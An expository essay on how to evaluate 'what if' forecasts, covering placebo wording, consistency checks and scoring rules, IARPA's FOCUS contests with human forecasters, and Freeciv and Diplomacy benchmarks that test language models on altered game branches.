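Adding "if the civilization becomes a republic" to a question may change a language model's forecast simply because the wording is different. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed the answer 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender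 bias.

The remedy is a placebo, an "if" clause that changes nothing, such as "if the game continues under its normal rules". *ForecastBench-Sim* tried such a placebo on one model. The evaluator asks for a baseline forecast, a placebo forecast and a forecast with the real intervention, and takes the difference between the last two as the forecaster's predicted effect. Yang and colleagues add that the placebo should change about as much text as the real edit, and that evaluators should compare probabilities, because counting flipped answers would miss a real change such as a shift from 95% to 85%.

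To test whether a forecaster assumes that anything mentioned must matter, the evaluator should use a clause that describes a real but irrelevant change, such as a city getting a new name. An empty clause doesn't reveal this assumption. The evaluator can make the change in a saved copy of the world and confirm that the outcomes stay the same.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Some errors can be found before anyone runs a rollout. If a forecaster gives a civilization a 50% chance of becoming a republic, and a 62% chance of riches if it does and 38% if it doesn't, the overall chance of riches must be 50%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten such checks and measured each violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. One check requires the probability of X, times the probability of Y given X, to equal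 the probability of both. Models that followed it more closely tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the check in the republic example, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11.

That check is also the wrong one for interventions. Imagine that half of all civilizations get rich only as republics, the other half only under some other government, and each chooses what suits it. All of them end rich. If an outsider imposed a republic on everyone, half would end rich, and the same goes for imposing anything else. A forecaster who answers 100%, 50% and 50% is right about all three, but a check built for observational forecasts would report an error. Interventional forecasts have to satisfy a different rule:

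P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(z) × P(Y|X, z)

The sum runs over the values z of the confounder. The rule holds if there is no other confounder and X does not affect this one. In the earlier table of republics, strength is the confounder, and the rule gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current models for each piece of this formula in separate conversations. One problem described 300 batteries from two production lines, whose technicians had chosen between slow and fast charging. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave a 67.35% chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging, which was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The model got every other piece right, and together those pieces gave the correct answer, 60.5%. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging on the same problem. The models' answers were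 otherwise almost perfectly consistent, but Potash had given them complete tables of counts and the identity of the confounder, neither of which a world report includes.

Potash also ran a broader test in which models had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average. GLM's inconsistency mostly disappeared when Potash averaged over three wordings of each question, while Gemini's persisted. An evaluator should therefore ask each question in several wordings before concluding that a forecaster's beliefs conflict, and should use separate chats, since *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within a single chat as a weaker test.

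Consistent answers can still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their consistency checks. When Yuan and colleagues adjusted a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers until no violations remained, its Brier score improved by only 2.79%. An evaluator who can run the altered branch should use these checks to find where a forecaster's reasoning goes wrong, and measure its accuracy against the rollouts.

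### One threshold or the whole distribution

"Will the treasury hold more than 200 gold?" is easier to ask than "How much will it hold?", but the two questions can favour different forecasters. Suppose one forecaster puts 80% on 300 gold and 20% on 100, another puts 90% on 2,000 and 10% on 100, and the treasury ends at 300. On the threshold question, the second forecaster does better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.04 (lower is better). On the CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores at every threshold, the first does better, with 8 against 1,379. Both 300 and 2,000 are above 200, so the threshold question doesn't penalise the second forecaster's large overestimate. *Is Capability a Liability?* found a reversal of this kind in the forecasts of real language models.

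An intervention can also change a distribution without changing the probability of crossing a particular threshold. Switching to a republic might double the risk of bankruptcy without changing the typical treasury, so a question about the typical treasury would show no effect. With many rollouts, the evaluator can compare the forecast distribution with the share of rollouts at or below each amount, which removes luck from the CRPS as well.

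The CRPS is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so errors about gold would outweigh errors about cities. *ForecastBench-Sim* therefore divides the score by a fixed range for each kind of question: 40 cities, 60 technologies or 2,000 gold. It also asks for only five points of the distribution, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so forecasters don't state how bad the worst tenth of cases could be. When a decision depends on one known limit, such as the number of hospital beds, a threshold question is better than the CRPS.

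### Which scores to report

No single number is enough, but an evaluator who can afford repeated, paired rollouts could report these five:

| Score | What it would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Excess in the baseline branch | How well the forecaster knows the undisturbed world |
| Excess in the altered branch, beside that of the no-effect forecast | Whether someone planning for the altered world could rely on the forecast |
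| Squared error of the effect, with its direction scored separately | Whether the forecaster knows what the intervention changes |
| Movement under placebo wording | How much of the claimed effect comes from the phrasing |
| CRPS in both branches | Whether the forecaster misjudges extreme outcomes that a threshold would miss |

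## How did human forecasters do when history could be re-run?

People faced such questions before language models did. In FOCUS, the "what if" programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams of forecasters studied one run of a simulated world and predicted how it would have gone if something had been different. The researchers ran the simulation many times with and without the change to check the predictions.

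IARPA was interested in the reviews that follow a failure. Such a review might conclude that analysts would have avoided their mistake by double-checking their assumptions. This is a "what if" claim, and if enough colleagues accept it, double-checking becomes standard practice. In its *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017), IARPA asked for methods that would take people through such reasoning step by step. It hoped that armies, hospitals and accident investigators would use them too.

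Most public information about the contest comes from the news site Quartz, which described the first round in 2020, before any of the researchers had published results. Its figures are therefore preliminary, and several of its sources had a stake in the outcome.

Four teams took part:

- Good Judgment entered 30 "superforecasters", people who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments about world events.
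- Raytheon BBN, a research firm, advertised in Dayton, Ohio, for members of the public who could spare 40 hours over two weeks. It kept those who did well enough on intelligence and personality tests.
- Charles River Analytics, another research firm, brought a method for making analysts consider several possible courses of events.
- Students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University in Pennsylvania served as the control group. They worked in small teams and got no extra training in counterfactual forecasting.

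Over a year, the superforecasters answered 100 questions about four simulations. They predicted how empires would fare in the strategy game Civilization V, how species would spread in CritterWorld, who would win at ReconBlindChess (a chess variant in which players can't directly see their opponent's pieces) and how an epidemic would unfold in PurplePox.

### What if the river had dried up?

In the Civilization V contest, the computer played all the civilizations. The forecasters then received a world report on the game, written by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. For one game, the report had 57 pages of charts, tables and analysis. In that game, the Inca became the leading power around turn 400 and were far ahead of everyone by turn 500. One question was whether the Inca would still have become the most powerful civilization by turn 500 if the river around their capital had dried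 up at turn 0.

Ezra Karger, then a PhD student in economics and later a co-author of *ForecastBench-Sim*, started work before he had read the report. IARPA allowed his team to simulate 50 games with six civilizations each, which gave him 300 observations. For a question about a civilization's population at turn 150, he counted how often the population fell into each range offered as an answer, a frequency that forecasters call a base rate.

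Counting doesn't help much, though, in forecasting which civilization ends up on top. Exactly one in six does, so the base rate is 17% however many games one simulates. To improve on it, the team had to work out what distinguished the winners, but the contest rules restricted them.

Philip Tetlock, who worked on FOCUS with the Good Judgment team, explained the rules in 2019 in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. The teams could study correlations in the games but couldn't change something in a game and re-run it themselves. IARPA banned machine learning because a program could have learned the game by playing it millions of times. It also withheld the game's code, so the teams didn't know how random the computer players' moves were. These rules were meant to leave forecasters about as ignorant as an analyst trying to learn from a past policy towards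 Iraq, although the forecasters could see the whole map, which no real analyst can.

These rules made confounding a problem. If civilizations with a river at their capital did better in the 50 games, some of their advantage might have come from better farmland, which would still be there after the river dried up.

Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist on the same team, began with the report and condensed its 57 pages into about 200 words. The team called this "gisting". Quartz prints one gist, written by a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, which divides a game into three periods. The civilizations expand peacefully until about turn 300, the Inca and Spain then come to dominate a continent each, and from turn 400 these two fight their neighbours and compete for the world. (This may have been a different game from the one in the river question, since it ends in a cold war between two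 roughly matched powers.)

Rich and Karger turned to the river only after that. They searched online forums about the game, questioned teammates who had played it and argued on video calls. They also considered whether the drought might help the Inca, since rivals might leave a weak neighbour alone and attack bigger threats first.

### One history or the average of many?

Read literally, the river question is a strict counterfactual about whether the Inca, who had already won this game, would have won it without the river. But according to Quartz, the researchers calculated the effects of their interventions by comparing many runs and taking the average. Unless they also kept the random events the same, they were answering an interventional question.

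The two answers can be far apart. Imagine that one of the six civilizations has a strong starting position and wins half of all games, while the other five win 10% each. The forecaster doesn't know which is which, but learns that the Inca won. There is then a 50% chance that the Inca had the strong start. If the researchers re-ran the same game with no change at all, the Inca would win with a probability of

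0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

Suppose that drying up the river would take away a third of the Inca's victories, whatever their start, and never turn a loss into a victory. Averaged over re-runs, they would then win 20% of the time. But if we hold the luck of the original game fixed, the chance that their victory survives the drought is two thirds, or 67%. That is a good answer to the literal question, but the forecasts are scored on a slightly different one, so someone who gave it would do much worse than someone who said 20%, by about 0.22 on the expected Brier score.

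The choice also affects which parts of the report are worth reading. If the researchers draw new random events from turn 0, a well-timed war at turn 450 may never happen, with or without the river. The map, the starting positions and the rules stay the same. So a forecaster should use the 57 pages mainly to judge how strong the Inca's position was at the start and how the game works, and shouldn't give much weight to what happened afterward. A gist that retells those events well could even hurt the forecast, if it makes them seem more inevitable than they were.

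### An epidemic on an island

The forecasters found PurplePox the hardest of the four simulations. They received data for one county on a fictional island and had to predict what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early on.

Karger blamed the difficulty on exponential growth. Suppose two epidemics start with the same number of cases and grow unchecked for 60 days. If cases double every five days in one and every six days in the other, they double 12 times in the first and ten times in the second, so the first ends up four times as large. A forecaster who is wrong about the doubling time by one day could therefore know exactly what share of infections a school closure prevents and still badly misjudge the number of cases.

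As with the Inca, Karger started from numbers and Rich from words. He read up on the models epidemiologists use and fitted one to the county's data, and she wrote a 150-word gist. They also talked to epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise the team, and both said this helped a lot. Their team was the most accurate on the epidemic questions overall.

Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers, also a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, then asked the epidemiologists for their own predictions. Mellers told Quartz that they were "way off", although they knew the type of model PurplePox was based on.

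The comparison favoured the superforecasters, who could use what the epidemiologists told them and add their own methods. It isn't enough to conclude that epidemiologists know less about epidemics than pharmacists and economists do. The epidemiologists had volunteered as advisers, and nothing suggests that they spent as long on the questions as the contestants or revised their answers as a team. Quartz also doesn't report how many epidemiologists there were or what they scored.

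Some similar evidence comes from outside the simulation. Warren Hatch, the chief executive of Good Judgment Corp., gave Quartz data on six weeks of predictions about Covid-19 in 2020. Forecasters on the firm's public website beat infectious-disease experts in five of the six weeks. But the firm sells forecasts, and these predictions were about the actual pandemic, not "what if" scenarios.

Tetlock saw the same thing in Civilization V. Some people who knew the game well forecast poorly, and some who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. He had more or less assumed that good players would be good forecasters. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested this happens because players learn which move is best but get little practice at predicting what follows from moves they would never consider. If that is right, the river question is especially hard for players,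 because no player would choose to dry up the river at their own capital.

### The first round

Good Judgment came first, with an accuracy score 0.6 standard deviations above the students'. Raytheon BBN came second, with a score 0.37 standard deviations above theirs, and Charles River scored about the same as the students.

Quartz doesn't say whose scores the standard deviation refers to. If it describes the spread among the students, and their scores followed a bell curve, the average Good Judgment score would be higher than about 73% of the students' scores, and the average Raytheon BBN score higher than about 64%. Those would be respectable leads, but smaller than the "walloping" Hatch described.

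Good Judgment won three of the five rounds of Civilization V and every round of the other simulations. The Civilization V result is weak evidence by itself, because even if all four teams had been equally good, there would have been a 41% chance that one of them won at least three rounds. The wins in the other simulations make luck a much less likely explanation for the team's lead.

The first-round figures don't show what caused the lead, though, because they compare whole teams, and each team differed from the students in both its people and its methods. Good Judgment had chosen its forecasters for their track records, and Raytheon BBN had screened its volunteers with tests. Separating the two causes would require teaching the method to a random half of a group of similar people and comparing the halves.

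For IARPA this is a serious gap. Kaitlyn Coffee, who managed Good Judgment's part of the project, said the agency wanted to know whether the findings could go into "a training module in Quantico". Training can't give analysts years of experience as superforecasters. Raytheon BBN's second place may be the more interesting result for this purpose, because its forecasters were members of the public with two weeks to spare, and their lead over the students was more than half as large as the superforecasters' lead. But the agency would still need to know how much of that lead came from the screening.

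### Working alone and together

Raytheon BBN designed its method to keep groups from settling on an answer too early, which Alice Leung, one of its researchers, said can happen when people brainstorm together. In the eight-step process, volunteers first looked for base rates on their own, then met to explain how they had arrived at them. They worked alone again to refine their views, looking at the most similar cases and thinking about causes, and then met a second time.

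The superforecasters used a version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation invented during the Cold War. Each forecaster makes a forecast alone and explains it anonymously, then reads the others' reasons and forecasts again.

Separate research by Mellers and colleagues suggests why the order matters. They asked people quantitative trivia questions, such as the populations of countries, before and after a group discussion. Nearly everyone thought the discussion had made them more accurate, but only about half had improved, and more than 40% of the discussions didn't improve the group's average. Discussion helped when the most confident members also knew the most, but did harm when they knew the least, because the others deferred to them.

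Charles River's method addressed a different mistake. In Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum*, the firm's scientist Ashley McDermott warned that analysts tend to follow a single path based on what has already happened. For instance, someone who has just read 57 pages about the Inca's rise may simply imagine the same rise with a dry riverbed. The firm's process has analysts gather and evaluate information, generate several possible paths, lay out the problem visually, and reason along each path before forecasting.

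This process brought no visible advantage over the students in the first round, although it sounds sensible. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes five versions of it for five sets of FOCUS questions and presents this as flexibility. An agency that wants to teach everyone one method might see it as a drawback.

### Using the first guess as well as the last

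Later contests in the programme used other simulations. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, reports a result from these contests about how to combine a team's answers. Teams of three followed a version of Raytheon BBN's process. Each participant trained for an hour on one of five simulations, including CritterWorld and the board game Stratego, and for three hours on the process. The teams then spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions, six for each of three altered scenarios.

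Participants first studied what happened in the original game. They then drew up a causal model with at least five factors, stating the direction and size of each factor's influence. They made a forecast, discussed disagreements with their teammates, and then made a final forecast.

Widmer and colleagues tried ten ways of combining these answers and compared each with a plain unweighted combination. The best was to include members' earlier forecasts along with their final ones, which lowered the error score by 0.0066. It seems odd that adding forecasts from before the discussion should help. But two forecasts by the same person contain partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Suppose first forecasts are typically off by 12 percentage points and final ones by 10, and the errors correlate at 0.5. The average squared error of the combined forecast is

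(12² + 10² + 2 × 0.5 × 12 × 10) / 4 = 91

compared with 100 for the final forecast alone. So the first forecast improves the result even though it is the worse of the two. This wouldn't work with a wild guess, but the participants had done most of their analysis before they made their first forecast.

Giving more weight to members who followed the process closely also improved the forecasts by 0.0052. Weighting members by their training scores made almost no difference. Weighting them by their teammates' confidence in them made the forecasts worse by 0.0034, which fits Mellers' finding about deferring to the wrong people.

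Another result bears on Tetlock's question about the Iraq war, whether people who are right about what actually happens deserve more trust about the alternatives. When Widmer and colleagues gave more weight to members with better "factual outcome accuracy", the counterfactual forecasts became slightly worse, by 0.0019. The measure probably reflects how well members judged what happened in the unaltered game. If so, the result doesn't support trusting such people more.

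All these differences are small, and the researchers present them without margins of error. The best of ten methods on one set of data will also tend to look better than it is. Keeping people's first forecasts and averaging them in is reasonable, since it takes no extra effort, but it shouldn't be expected to help much.

IARPA still listed FOCUS as current research in December 2020. It has since written that the programme tested its methods on hundreds of people and helped analysts answer "what if" questions about history correctly. It gives no scores to support this, and there seem to be no published final results for the whole programme.

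### Does the skill carry over?

Don Moore, a psychologist at Berkeley who had worked on Good Judgment's earlier project but not on FOCUS, told Quartz that he doubted whether the superforecasters' lessons apply in other fields. His research suggested that people who overcome their overconfidence in one field may remain overconfident in others, and he thought forecasting skill might also fail to transfer.

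Tetlock was also cautious in a 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*. He called the transfer of training "somewhat on the modest side" and advised people to practise on judgments close to the ones they care about. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the evidence from Good Judgment's earlier tournament, lists past performance in the same broad domain first among the things associated with accurate forecasting.

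The first round of FOCUS is evidence against the strongest version of Moore's doubt. Good Judgment had picked its forecasters for their record on world events, and neither Rich nor Karger had ever played Civilization. Their team still came first on questions about empires, animal species, chess and an epidemic, which would be surprising if forecasting skill were limited to one field.

However, the team had more than general skill to rely on. Its members included Civilization players, and it had epidemiologists to consult and 50 practice games to learn how the game tends to go. Part of what it carried over may have been a talent for quickly learning what it needed to know about a new field. That talent won't help much where there is nobody to ask and nothing to practise on.

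By Mellers' and Tetlock's accounts, many of the epidemiologists and experienced players did badly. They knew the subject but were not used to forecasting with probabilities. The superforecasters did well, even though the subject was new to them. Perhaps forecasters can apply habits such as starting from base rates and revising their answers in a new field more easily than experts can turn their knowledge into good probabilities.

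Moore could accept all of this and still doubt that a course in forecasting would help an analyst much. The superforecasters may have done well because they are clever and careful, and would do well at most things. Raytheon BBN's volunteers are better evidence of what training can do, but they too had passed an intelligence test. It would help to know whether the individuals who did best in Civilization V also did best on PurplePox, and whether this still held among people with equal test scores, but team averages can't show this.

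## How do language models do when a strategy game is copied and altered?

Ezra Karger, who had counted base rates for the winning team in FOCUS, later helped build a test of this kind for language models. He, Jaeho Lee and Nick Merrill of the Forecasting Research Institute published *ForecastBench-Sim* in June 2026. It uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, and builds on CivRealm, an interface that lets AI programs play Freeciv. In ForecastBench-Sim, rule-based computer players run all the civilizations, and the language models only make forecasts.

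### One world and its questions

The world report describes each game up to turn 60. One game has five civilizations on a map of 78 by 52 tiles. The Komi lead, with 19 cities in the north-east and 261 gold. The Lippians hold a smaller but growing area in the middle and have 325 gold. The Swiss have the largest treasury, 455 gold, but no land. The report also gives each quantity every five turns and lists events. On turn 60, for instance, the Swiss discovered The Republic, the technology that allows a republican government.

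The benchmark turns each report into numerical and yes-or-no questions. Here is a matched pair:

- "How many cities will Komi have at turn 240?"
- "Will Komi have more than 25 cities at turn 240?"

A forecaster answers the numerical question with five figures, such as 8, 15, 24, 32 and 40. These mean a 10% chance of at most 8 cities, a 25% chance of at most 15, a 50% chance of at most 24, and so on. A forecaster who gives these figures should answer the yes-or-no question with a little under 50%.

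The questions cover every 30th turn from 90 to 270. There are 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, but they come from only 11 worlds, and the answers within a world are closely related. If a neighbour conquers the Komi at turn 100, that determines their city count, territory and population for every later turn. A few wars could therefore account for a difference between two models' average scores.

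Lee, Merrill and Karger also checked whether the models could read the report by asking them 727 questions about turn 60 itself. Of the nine models with detailed results, Gemini 3 Pro had the worst Brier score on the yes-or-no checks, 0.032. A model that was certain of every answer and wrong on about 3% of them would get the same score. Misreading the report therefore explains little of the models' errors about the future.

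### Forecasts about the unaltered game

Those errors were large. The nine models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models' average score was 0.205 for turn 90, 0.287 for turn 210 and 0.264 for turn 270. So on questions about turns 210 and 270, the models would on average have done better by answering 50% every time, because they were too confident about outcomes they could barely predict.

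The numerical forecasts got worse even faster. The average CRPS, as a share of the fixed range for each quantity, rose from 0.134 at turn 90 to 0.639 at turn 270. Across all dates, o3 did best with 0.283 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with 0.590.

Treasuries are especially hard to predict. *Is Capability a Liability?*, which uses the same kind of worlds, found that treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds. The Komi treasury in the sample report grows at every step, from 50 gold to 261, but that growth may not continue. By turns 240 and 270, about half of all treasuries in the paper were below a model's 10th-percentile forecast, when only about 10% should have been.

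Ten members of the public also answered 24 of the numerical questions, about two worlds, by spreading their probability over five ranges for each quantity. Their average error was 0.171, and the error of their pooled forecast was 0.154. Giving each range the same probability would have given an error of 0.152. Pooling couldn't have made the error higher than the individual average, because under the CRPS an averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores.

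People may still be able to forecast such games. The superforecasters in FOCUS did well at a similar task, but they had teammates, practice games and far more experience. We also can't conclude from 0.154 that the ten people beat the models. The models' scores cover more worlds and dates, and the five ranges probably limited how far off a person could be, whereas a model could give any amount of gold.

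### Adding a republic or 500 gold

Lee, Merrill and Karger copied the saved game at turn 60, and in the copy they either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. The extra gold would nearly triple the Komi civilization's treasury.

All nine models had a positive intervention gain, meaning that being told of the change brought their forecasts closer to what happened in the altered branch. The average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

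The agreement among all nine models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmark compared their forecasts with the same altered games. If a war in one of those games happened to ruin the new republic, every model that had become more pessimistic would have scored better.

Overconfidence could also produce gains of this size without any knowledge of what a republic does, because a forecast that starts far too high improves when it is lowered. If an event has a 50% chance of happening with or without a republic, a model that lowers its forecast from 90% to 85% when told about the republic has an expected gain of 0.0375. The models' scores on later turns suggest that they were overconfident, so this explanation is plausible. A placebo that makes a real but trivial change to the game would test this explanation.

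The researchers themselves call the pilots "demonstrations rather than a fully powered intervention benchmark".

### A placebo result that is hard to interpret

The pilots did include a placebo, though it was an empty "if" clause, not a real change to the game. Lee, Merrill and Karger tried it on Claude Opus 4.5, which is not one of the nine models with reported gains:

| Question put to Opus 4.5 | Brier score |
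| --- | --- |
| No condition | 0.169 |
| Empty condition | 0.165 |
| Switch to a republic | 0.360 |

The paper concludes that the model reacted to the content of the condition and not just to the presence of one. But a score of 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Nine models apparently improved when they were told about the republic, while Opus 4.5 got much worse.

Whether these results conflict depends on which branch the forecasts were compared with. To measure the gains, the researchers compared both of a model's forecasts with the altered branch. *ForecastBench-Sim* doesn't say in its text which branch they used for the placebo test.

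If all three scores come from the altered branch, the gain for Opus 4.5 was 0.169 − 0.360, or −0.191. That is a loss about three times the size of the largest gain among the nine models. This could happen on a small set of questions, but it would be strange for a model of the same generation.

If they used the baseline branch throughout, 0.360 isn't a bad result. It would only mean that the model, once told about a republic, moved its forecast away from what happens without one, as a forecaster should whenever the republic makes a difference.

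They may also have compared each forecast with the branch it was about. This would fit the positive gains of the other models, because the original forecasts of Opus 4.5 might have scored worse than 0.360 in the altered branch. But the same forecasts would then have scored 0.169 in one branch and more than 0.360 in the other. A changed outcome can add at most 1 to a question's score, so at least 19% of the questions would have had different answers in the two branches. The republic may have had that large an effect, or single runs of the two branches may have differed by luck.

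If the outcomes were the same for all three scores, we can safely conclude that Opus 4.5 reacted to the content. Its typical error, the square root of the Brier score, rose from 0.41 to 0.60, so with the same outcomes its forecasts must typically have moved by at least 19 percentage points, though not necessarily in the right direction. If the outcomes differed, the score could have risen even if the model repeated its baseline forecasts exactly.

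The forecasts may have changed in response to the placebo even though the average score was 0.165 instead of 0.169, because moves up on some questions and down on others could produce the same average. It would be better to report how far the forecasts moved, along with the outcomes in both branches.

### Edits that should hardly matter

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, measures this movement. It ran 475 Freeciv worlds with three to ten civilizations each and tested eleven more recent models. It ran four branches from a saved game: an unaltered control, a repeat of the control to check that the replay worked, a branch with a real edit, and a branch with a placebo edit.

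The placebo is a small change to the game itself. For example, a real edit might raise a civilization's aggression by 90 points, while its placebo raises it by 3. Another real edit destroys large cities, and its placebo destroys the same number of small ones. The eleven kinds of edit also include changes to the treasury, to research and to how often disasters strike.

While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues learned that some edits don't last. When Freeciv reloads a saved game, the computer players recalculate some of its values and immediately reconsider their form of government. The researchers therefore give a civilization a technology such as The Republic, rather than switching its government directly, and let the computer player decide whether to use it. If it does, one to five turns of anarchy follow before the new government takes over.

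*ForecastBench-Sim* created its republics by switching the government directly, and it doesn't report how long they lasted. If some civilizations soon went back to despotism, the right forecast for them would have been close to no change, though the paper's version of Freeciv may behave differently.

The effect of extra gold also fades. A computer player with a full treasury shifts from taxes to research and spends more, so its treasury drifts back towards its trend over some tens of turns. Li and colleagues therefore measure the effect of a treasury edit on the treasury no more than 30 turns later. The earlier pilots used horizons of 30 to 210 turns. A forecast that the Komi would be 500 gold richer at turn 270 would probably have been wrong.

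### Right direction, wrong size

Li and colleagues take the model's forecast with the edit, subtract its forecast without the edit, and compare this predicted effect with the actual difference between the branches. They call the resulting score *capture*:

capture = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effect|)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always says that nothing will change scores 0. A negative score means that the model would have done better to ignore the edit. These are results for some of the models when they could see the whole map. The last two columns give the average distance that the forecasts moved, on a scale that makes different quantities comparable:

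| Model | Direction right | Capture | Movement, real edit | Movement, placebo edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GLM 5.3 | 57% | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | −0.35 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | −0.60 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | −0.61 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. This is better than it looks, because the researchers ran each branch only once, and luck drives branches apart. In one comparison of edited and unedited branches, only 13% of the saved turns matched exactly. Li and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew the true effects would get the direction right only about 71% of the time. (They normalize the scores in their main results by a figure of 92%, but this applies only to effects that stand out clearly from the noise.)

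The models did best on obvious effects. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next got the direction right in 60% of all cases, but in 77% of short-horizon cases about the quantity that the edit changed directly, such as how much gold a civilization has after being given some.

GLM 5.3 made the best ordinary numerical forecasts of all eleven models but got the direction of only 57% of changes right, partly because missing answers count as wrong and it left out more than most models did. Among the changes it did predict, it got the direction right 63% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 57% is therefore weak evidence that forecasting the undisturbed game and forecasting an effect are separate skills.

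The models were much worse at predicting the size of effects than their direction. All eleven had negative capture when they could see the whole map. When they saw only what one civilization could see, only Opus 5 scored above zero, at +0.01. Noise in the outcomes can't be the main reason for the negative scores, because a forecaster who predicts no change scores 0 however noisy the branches are. Even when the models had the direction right, between 17% and 35% of their predicted effects were more than twice the actual size.

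Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions on only a tenth of the saved games, so their figures are less certain than the others. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on a still smaller sample, where it scored 36.6 overall, compared with 29.5 for Opus 5. The overall score combines several tasks, and the researchers don't report how GPT-6 Astra did on interventions alone.

### Do the models overreact, or just vary?

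Nearly every model changed its forecasts about as much for a trivial edit as for a serious one, as the last two columns of the table show. Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to edits.

Another explanation is that the models' answers vary from one query to the next. The predicted effect is the difference between two separate answers, and the open models drew their words at random with a temperature of 1. Suppose random variation alone leads a model to forecast a treasury of 300 gold without the edit and 350 with it. The benchmark would still record a predicted effect of 50 gold. The researchers didn't measure how much the answers vary when a model gets the same question twice, so we can't tell how much of the movement is overreaction. An evaluator could easily measure this variation by asking the baseline question again.

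One experiment fits this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol received a manual with the game's rules and regularities from 447 other worlds, along with a programming tool and space for notes. It also answered the questions about a saved game in sequence, so that it could coordinate its forecasts with and without the edit. Its capture rose from −0.60 to +0.13, and it got the direction right 76% of the time. Its forecasts hardly changed for placebo edits.

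The manual could also explain the improvement, but there is some evidence against this. In a separate experiment, three other models got a short note on how each kind of edit works, such as how a computer player spends extra gold. With the whole map visible, the note improved one model's score and lowered the other two, and all three stayed below zero. The notes were much shorter than the manual and the samples were small, so this doesn't rule out the manual. Still, anyone who uses a language model to compare two plans should probably ask about both in the same conversation.

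Practice helped in a similar way. Li and colleagues let Qwen3.8-Flash-Next study three complete games and write notes for itself. Its ordinary forecasts improved, and its capture rose from −0.51 to −0.28. But it improved just as much on the placebo edits, from −0.59 to −0.34. The notes seem to have made the model's forecasts steadier without helping it recognize which edits matter.

The researchers also had five models write a small simulation of the game, run it 50 times with different seeds, and use the results as their forecast. On 30 saved games, this improved GPT-5.6 Sol's capture from −0.53 to −0.24. The other four models were tested on a larger sample and did worse with simulations than with reasoning alone.

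## Can a negotiation be replayed to test forecasts about the other players?

In the Freeciv tests, rule-based programs play the civilizations, and the forecaster mostly judges how cities and treasuries will develop. But many practical "what if" questions are about how somebody will respond, such as whether the other side would accept a lower offer or stop attacking if it got an apology. The board game Diplomacy suits such questions well.

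In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and whoever captures 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private pairs, and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Their promises are not binding. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a French player who believes Italy's false promise to move an army to Munich and loses Burgundy, then Marseilles, to Germany.

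The game has no dice, so the same board and orders always produce the same next board. The only uncertainty about a turn is what the players will decide. If the players are language models, they may decide differently each time, so an evaluator still has to replay the turn many times.

### Replaying a single phase

For years, only specially trained programs could play the full game of Diplomacy, including its negotiations. The best known is Meta's Cicero, which ranked in the top 10% of regular players in an online league, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that describes the board in text, so ordinary language models can play without special training.

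Whole games are expensive to repeat and vary a lot, so Duffy and colleagues introduced *Critical State Analysis*. The experimenter freezes the game at one phase, changes something such as a player's instructions, and replays only that phase 30 to 120 times. This takes about 1/80 of the tokens needed to play the same number of games to 1930. With small models, 120 replays cost less than $10.

Saving such a game is fairly simple because the software keeps each player's memory as text. This memory consists of the player's goals, a private diary, past orders and a label that places every other power on a five-step scale from "Enemy" to "Ally".

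In one experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships using a specified kind of appeal. They ran 20 trials per appeal and repeated the experiment with different models as Turkey. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, played all the other powers. A power counted as persuaded if it changed Turkey's label from "Enemy" to anything better.

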